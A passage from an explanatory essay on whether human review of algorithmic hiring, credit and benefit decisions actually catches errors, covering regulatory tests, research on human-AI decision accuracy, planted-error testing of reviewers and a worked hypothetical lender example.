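These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

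| Test | What triggers it | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, coverage | An output materially influences a decision, which the rules presume if the decision-maker saw it | Review substantial other information independently, with enough time, authority and expertise | The organisation, to rebut the presumption |
| Colorado, later review | A covered decision goes against someone who then asks for a review | Understand the output, consider primary evidence, change the decision and not default to the system | The organisation, if it refuses a review as commercially unreasonable |
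| California, privacy rules | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision | In practice the business, which holds the records |
| California, SB 947 as introduced | An employer uses an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone | Corroborate the output independently | In practice the employer, which needs the other evidence |
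| UK | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Weigh the individual case and change the outcome | The organisation |
| EU, Article 14 | The system has a high-risk use | Understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | The developer for the design, and the user organisation for its staff |

### When the record becomes a ritual

Consumer groups had the opposite worry from business. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, welcomed Colorado's proposed rules in October but warned that many of them would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. An organisation that rebuts the presumption no longer has to provide the notices, the explanation or the review, so it has a strong reason to produce whatever evidence will rebut it.

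Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment to the Department appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records made at the time that show what the human decision-maker actually considered. Thornhill also wanted organisations to give reasons that people can dispute. For example, an applicant who learns that an employer recorded four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve can check whether it missed any. She would not know what to check if she learned only that the employer had considered "employment information".

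Records made at the time are more reliable than a manager's recollection a year later, but people can produce them without thinking. An employer might require the recruiter to tick a box saying "I have independently reviewed this application" before she can reject anyone. After a few hundred files, she will tick it as automatically as she used to click "reject". If the form asks for a sentence of reasons, she can paste the same one each time or have a chatbot write it from the score. Cigna's process also produced a doctor's sign-off for every denial, and the dispute is about what the doctor did before signing.

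Recruiters have little experience of recording how they reach decisions. Staney, who has worked in the industry for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached one, although employers have long tracked how fast recruiters work. Colorado's requirement of reasonably necessary time could help, because an investigator can compare a claim of careful review with the number of files a recruiter closed that day. A recruiter who rejected 240 people in an eight-hour shift had an average of two minutes for each.

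Under Colorado's rules, an employer needs its best evidence when a manager agrees with the software, because a decision against the output already counts in the employer's favour. Home Office staff, by contrast, had to explain their decisions only when they rejected the system's recommendation. Colorado's approach removes that reason to go along with the system, but it could encourage managers to depart from it for show. A manager who sometimes hires the second-ranked candidate will look more independent, even if the first was better.

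Even a genuine record shows only that somebody did the work. A manager could keep full notes on 100 applicants and miss every error in the software's scores. None of these tests requires an organisation to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch.

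## Setting the boundary between advice and decision in an organisation

An organisation can measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, even where no law requires it, but it first has to decide what the reviewers are for. It can let the software decide and give people a way to appeal, use the software's output as advice to a person who decides, or keep the software out of the decision. Many of the UK employers that spoke to the ICO had avoided this choice. They called their tools decision support, but the software in effect rejected low-scoring applicants.

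Automating a decision openly can be better than pretending that somebody reviews it, because people then know what they are contesting. But appeals cannot be the only check. American patients appealed only 18% of the nursing-facility refusals that the health department's inspector general examined, even though nearly all of those appeals succeeded.

### Green's case against relying on human review

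Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

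Green cites a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the tool's scores as long as they kept their own discretion, and upheld a sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score that may never change a sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

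After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the companies and the police leadership more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. An algorithm could make most decisions of a given kind if those decisions need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. If the decisions need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and an algorithm should help them only if rigorous research shows a benefit. The agency would also need evidence that any planned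 human oversight works. Developers would test the oversight on laypeople, then on practitioners in a lab, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. Green would ban some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate they became.

Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping. Screeners in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were far too low, because they could see the family's records and had heard the allegation. People's ability to detect errors depends on the information they have, so a general verdict on human oversight is a poor guide to a particular workplace. This strengthens Green's demand for evidence, since an agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well as Allegheny's.

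In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as a task that an organisation has to design, assign to trained people and evaluate by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Sterz and colleagues had also proposed judging oversight by how much it reduces risk. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, some people correct single outputs while others look for problems across many cases, such as unequal treatment of a group. Green's criticism applies only to people judging one output at a time, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Gaube and colleagues also accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible.

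A more practical objection is that Green's default could protect a bad human process. If an agency has to prove that a new tool works but never has to test its existing decisions, it may keep the worse of the two. The evidence should therefore compare the new arrangement with current practice, as the MASAI trial did for breast screening. Like Green, the EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

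### When people and AI do better together

Ideally, a person reviewing an AI's output would do better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

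The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

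This average may not hold for every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappeared in newer research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it offers little evidence about conventional credit scores.

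Both analyses suggest dividing the work instead of having a person check everything the AI does. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. Risk-based reading in breast screening is an example of dividing the work this way.

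An organisation should test its staff alone, the software alone and both together on the same cases. If the software alone does best, asking somebody to confirm each output may add mistakes as well as cost. A person may still have to decide, either because the law requires it or because the decision involves things that the accuracy test leaves out. In such cases the software can still be useful, because people usually do better with AI than without it.

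### Asking reviewers to think first

If reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, the recommendation cannot influence that first judgement, but they may then ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the same finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step seems to have added little time.

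For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). If these figures hold, diagnosing first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be due to chance. But those who diagnosed first revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. The dermatologists who used CORA revised their answers much more readily, perhaps because it cited sources.

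Other prompts can make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

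The table shows how participants did at finding the ingredient. The researchers found no significant differences between the three prompts, so it combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

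The prompts reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not remove it, since people without AI still did much better on those questions. The prompts also did not raise overall accuracy. They would better suit an organisation that fears a few serious AI errors than one that only wants higher average accuracy. Participants found the versions with prompts more complex, and tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort benefited significantly from the prompts when the AI was wrong.

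A 30-second wait would add only 12.5 hours to the review of 1,500 loan files. But loan officers who handle hundreds of files may learn to look away until the wait is over, and a 15-minute experiment cannot show whether the wait would still help if they did.

### Changing what reviewers see

A lender could show a loan officer the payslips, the missed payments and a note that two income figures disagree, but no score and no ticked "decline" box. Green lists decision support without a specific recommendation as a promising idea that needs testing. The software could still influence her decision through the facts it highlights. She would also lose any useful information in the score, and the child-protection teams in Colorado did better when they could see one. The lender could test the idea by hiding the recommendation on a random half of its files and comparing the decisions.

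A clearer screen does not necessarily make people better at finding mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check AI agents' work so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that judged the new screen by asking staff whether they liked it could mistake their confidence for better oversight.

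Reviewers also need to see some of the cases that the software filtered out. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. That may be too few to catch rare mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 job applicants, the software left 15 strong candidates among the 950 whom the recruiter never saw. A random 10% sample of those 950 would contain one or two of the 15 on average, and about one time in five it would contain none. The employer could then wrongly conclude that its filter was working well.

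The sample is more useful if the recruiter doesn't know which applications the software rejected. An employer could mix the 95 sampled applications with the 50 on the shortlist, remove the scores, and ask her whom she would interview. If she picks someone the software rejected, that person should get an interview. The EDPS gives no figures for how much sampling improves decisions, and the benefit will depend on whether anybody acts on the results.

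### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by giving them cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airports have long tested screeners this way, using software that inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message immediately identifies it as a test, and she has to examine the bag again without the planted image. Real weapons are rare, so the tests may also keep screeners alert by giving them something to find.

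Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). Screeners who found more of the planted items were also more likely to find real ones that testers tried to smuggle through. But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted ones. Planted errors can therefore show who is better at the task, or whether performance is changing, but they can overstate how many real errors people catch.

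A few tests per person are not enough. It took about 100 planted images per screener before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them rather than luck. If a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which required 214 images on average.

Regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for reviewers of AI. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies, provided they do not affect individuals or impair reviewers' work. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers misleading information. Neither document reports how well such tests work in an office. A test with an inserted gun also has an obvious right answer, which a borderline loan application may not have.

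Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. A test in the first week would miss the reliance that builds up over months of good advice.

### Workload and penalties

Reviewers need enough time, and they tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore performance. A loan officer reads documents at her own pace, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to her, but a limit on files per shift would at least prevent an employer from assigning more than anyone could read. The EDPS suggests such a limit and advises against giving reviewers other tasks at the same time. Doubling the time for each file doubles the staff hours, but the benefit is harder to calculate, so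 an organisation should compare detection rates at different workloads before fixing the limit.

The organisation should also stop penalising people for disagreeing with the software. naviHealth allegedly set staff a target of staying within 1% of a forecast, which would have undermined any training in independent judgement. Removing formal penalties may not be enough, though. In interviews after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and banking professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

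Rewarding disagreement could make staff rely too little on the software. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when their evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to randomly overruling 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. Counting overrides could have the same effect, so it is safer to judge staff on cases with known answers, including some where the software is right.

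### A hypothetical lender

In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications. Its software automatically approves 8,500 clear cases and sends the other 1,500 to staff with a recommendation. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours. The lender sends every possible refusal to a person because repayment records will reveal its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals. It tells customers that software decides the 8,500 approvals and staff decide the rest.

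To test the review, the lender plants 200 files with wrong recommendations among the 1,500. It builds them from closed applications with changed names, so no real applicant is waiting for an answer. When an officer enters her decision on one, the system withdraws the file before it triggers a letter, a payment or a credit-record entry. The system also keeps the file out of the model's training data. Somebody outside the review team checks that the system has withdrawn all 200. If the lender instead changed the recommendation on a live application, it would have to restore the correct one and have an officer decide the case again.

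The 200 files take another 33 hours. If staff catch 100 of them, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of about seven percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The true rate for errors like these is probably between 43% and 57%. With 40 planted files for each of five officers, the margin of error for any one officer would be about 15 points, so the lender should use the result to judge its process and not to rank its staff.

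The lender also needs to know how often staff reject good recommendations. A senior officer therefore rechecks 235 ordinary files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. She concludes that the software was wrong in about 15% of them, which would mean 225 wrong recommendations in the 1,500 files. The table applies the error formula given at the start to four possible test results.

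| Wrong recommendations caught | Correct ones wrongly overridden | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left (225 without review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 180 | 51 | 96 |
| 50% | 4% | 112 | 51 | 164 |
| 50% | 10% | 112 | 128 | 240 |
| 20% | 4% | 45 | 51 | 231 |

If officers catch 80% of the wrong recommendations and make few false overrides, the lender can keep its review and repeat the test later. If they catch only 50% and have a false override rate of 4%, the review prevents about 61 errors and takes roughly four hours of work per error prevented. That may be worth the time, but half of the wrong recommendations still get through, so the lender should try to improve the review, for example by having officers record their own view first.

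If staff catch 50% of wrong recommendations but override 10% of correct ones, they add more errors than they remove. Encouraging them to disagree more would probably make this worse. They need clearer guidance on when an override is justified, and perhaps better evidence in the file. If they catch 20% of wrong recommendations and override 4% of correct ones, they miss most errors, and the review again does slightly more harm than good. The lender should redesign the review and test it again. If the result is no better, the lender should stop calling the review oversight.

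The lender would then have to return to the original choice. If officers judge these files better than the software when they cannot see its recommendation, the lender should let them decide without it. If the software does better and the law allows it, the lender could automate the refusals too, with an explanation and an appeal to someone who reviews the file afresh. Keeping the signatures would take 250 hours and falsely reassure applicants.

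The lender should set its pass mark before the test, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. If the software is wrong in 15% of cases and staff override 4% of its correct recommendations, they must catch more than about 23% of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. The 15% and 4% are both estimates, so a detection rate just above 23% would be weak evidence that the review helps. The lender should also count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

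The seven-point margin accounts only for chance, and the choice of planted errors could matter more. If half of the 200 are obvious, such as an income figure that contradicts the payslip, staff might catch 80% of those and only 20% of the subtle ones. The test would then show a catch rate of 50%. But if nine out of ten of the software's real mistakes are subtle, staff are catching only about 26% of them. The lender should plant copies of mistakes the software has made, in similar proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

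The planted files also raise the share of wrong recommendations from 15% to 25%, so staff may notice more errors than they usually would. Spreading the 200 planted files over four batches of 1,500 applications each would keep the share below 18%, but the lender would have to wait longer for its answer.

The ICO expects organisations to document how they sample cases and what error rate they will tolerate, to log overrides with reasons, and to report test results to senior managers. The lender would still need separate records of what officers read in each case, because a good average detection rate is not legal evidence that anyone properly reviewed a particular application. When its supplier updates the model, the lender has to test the review again, because staff who learned to spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.
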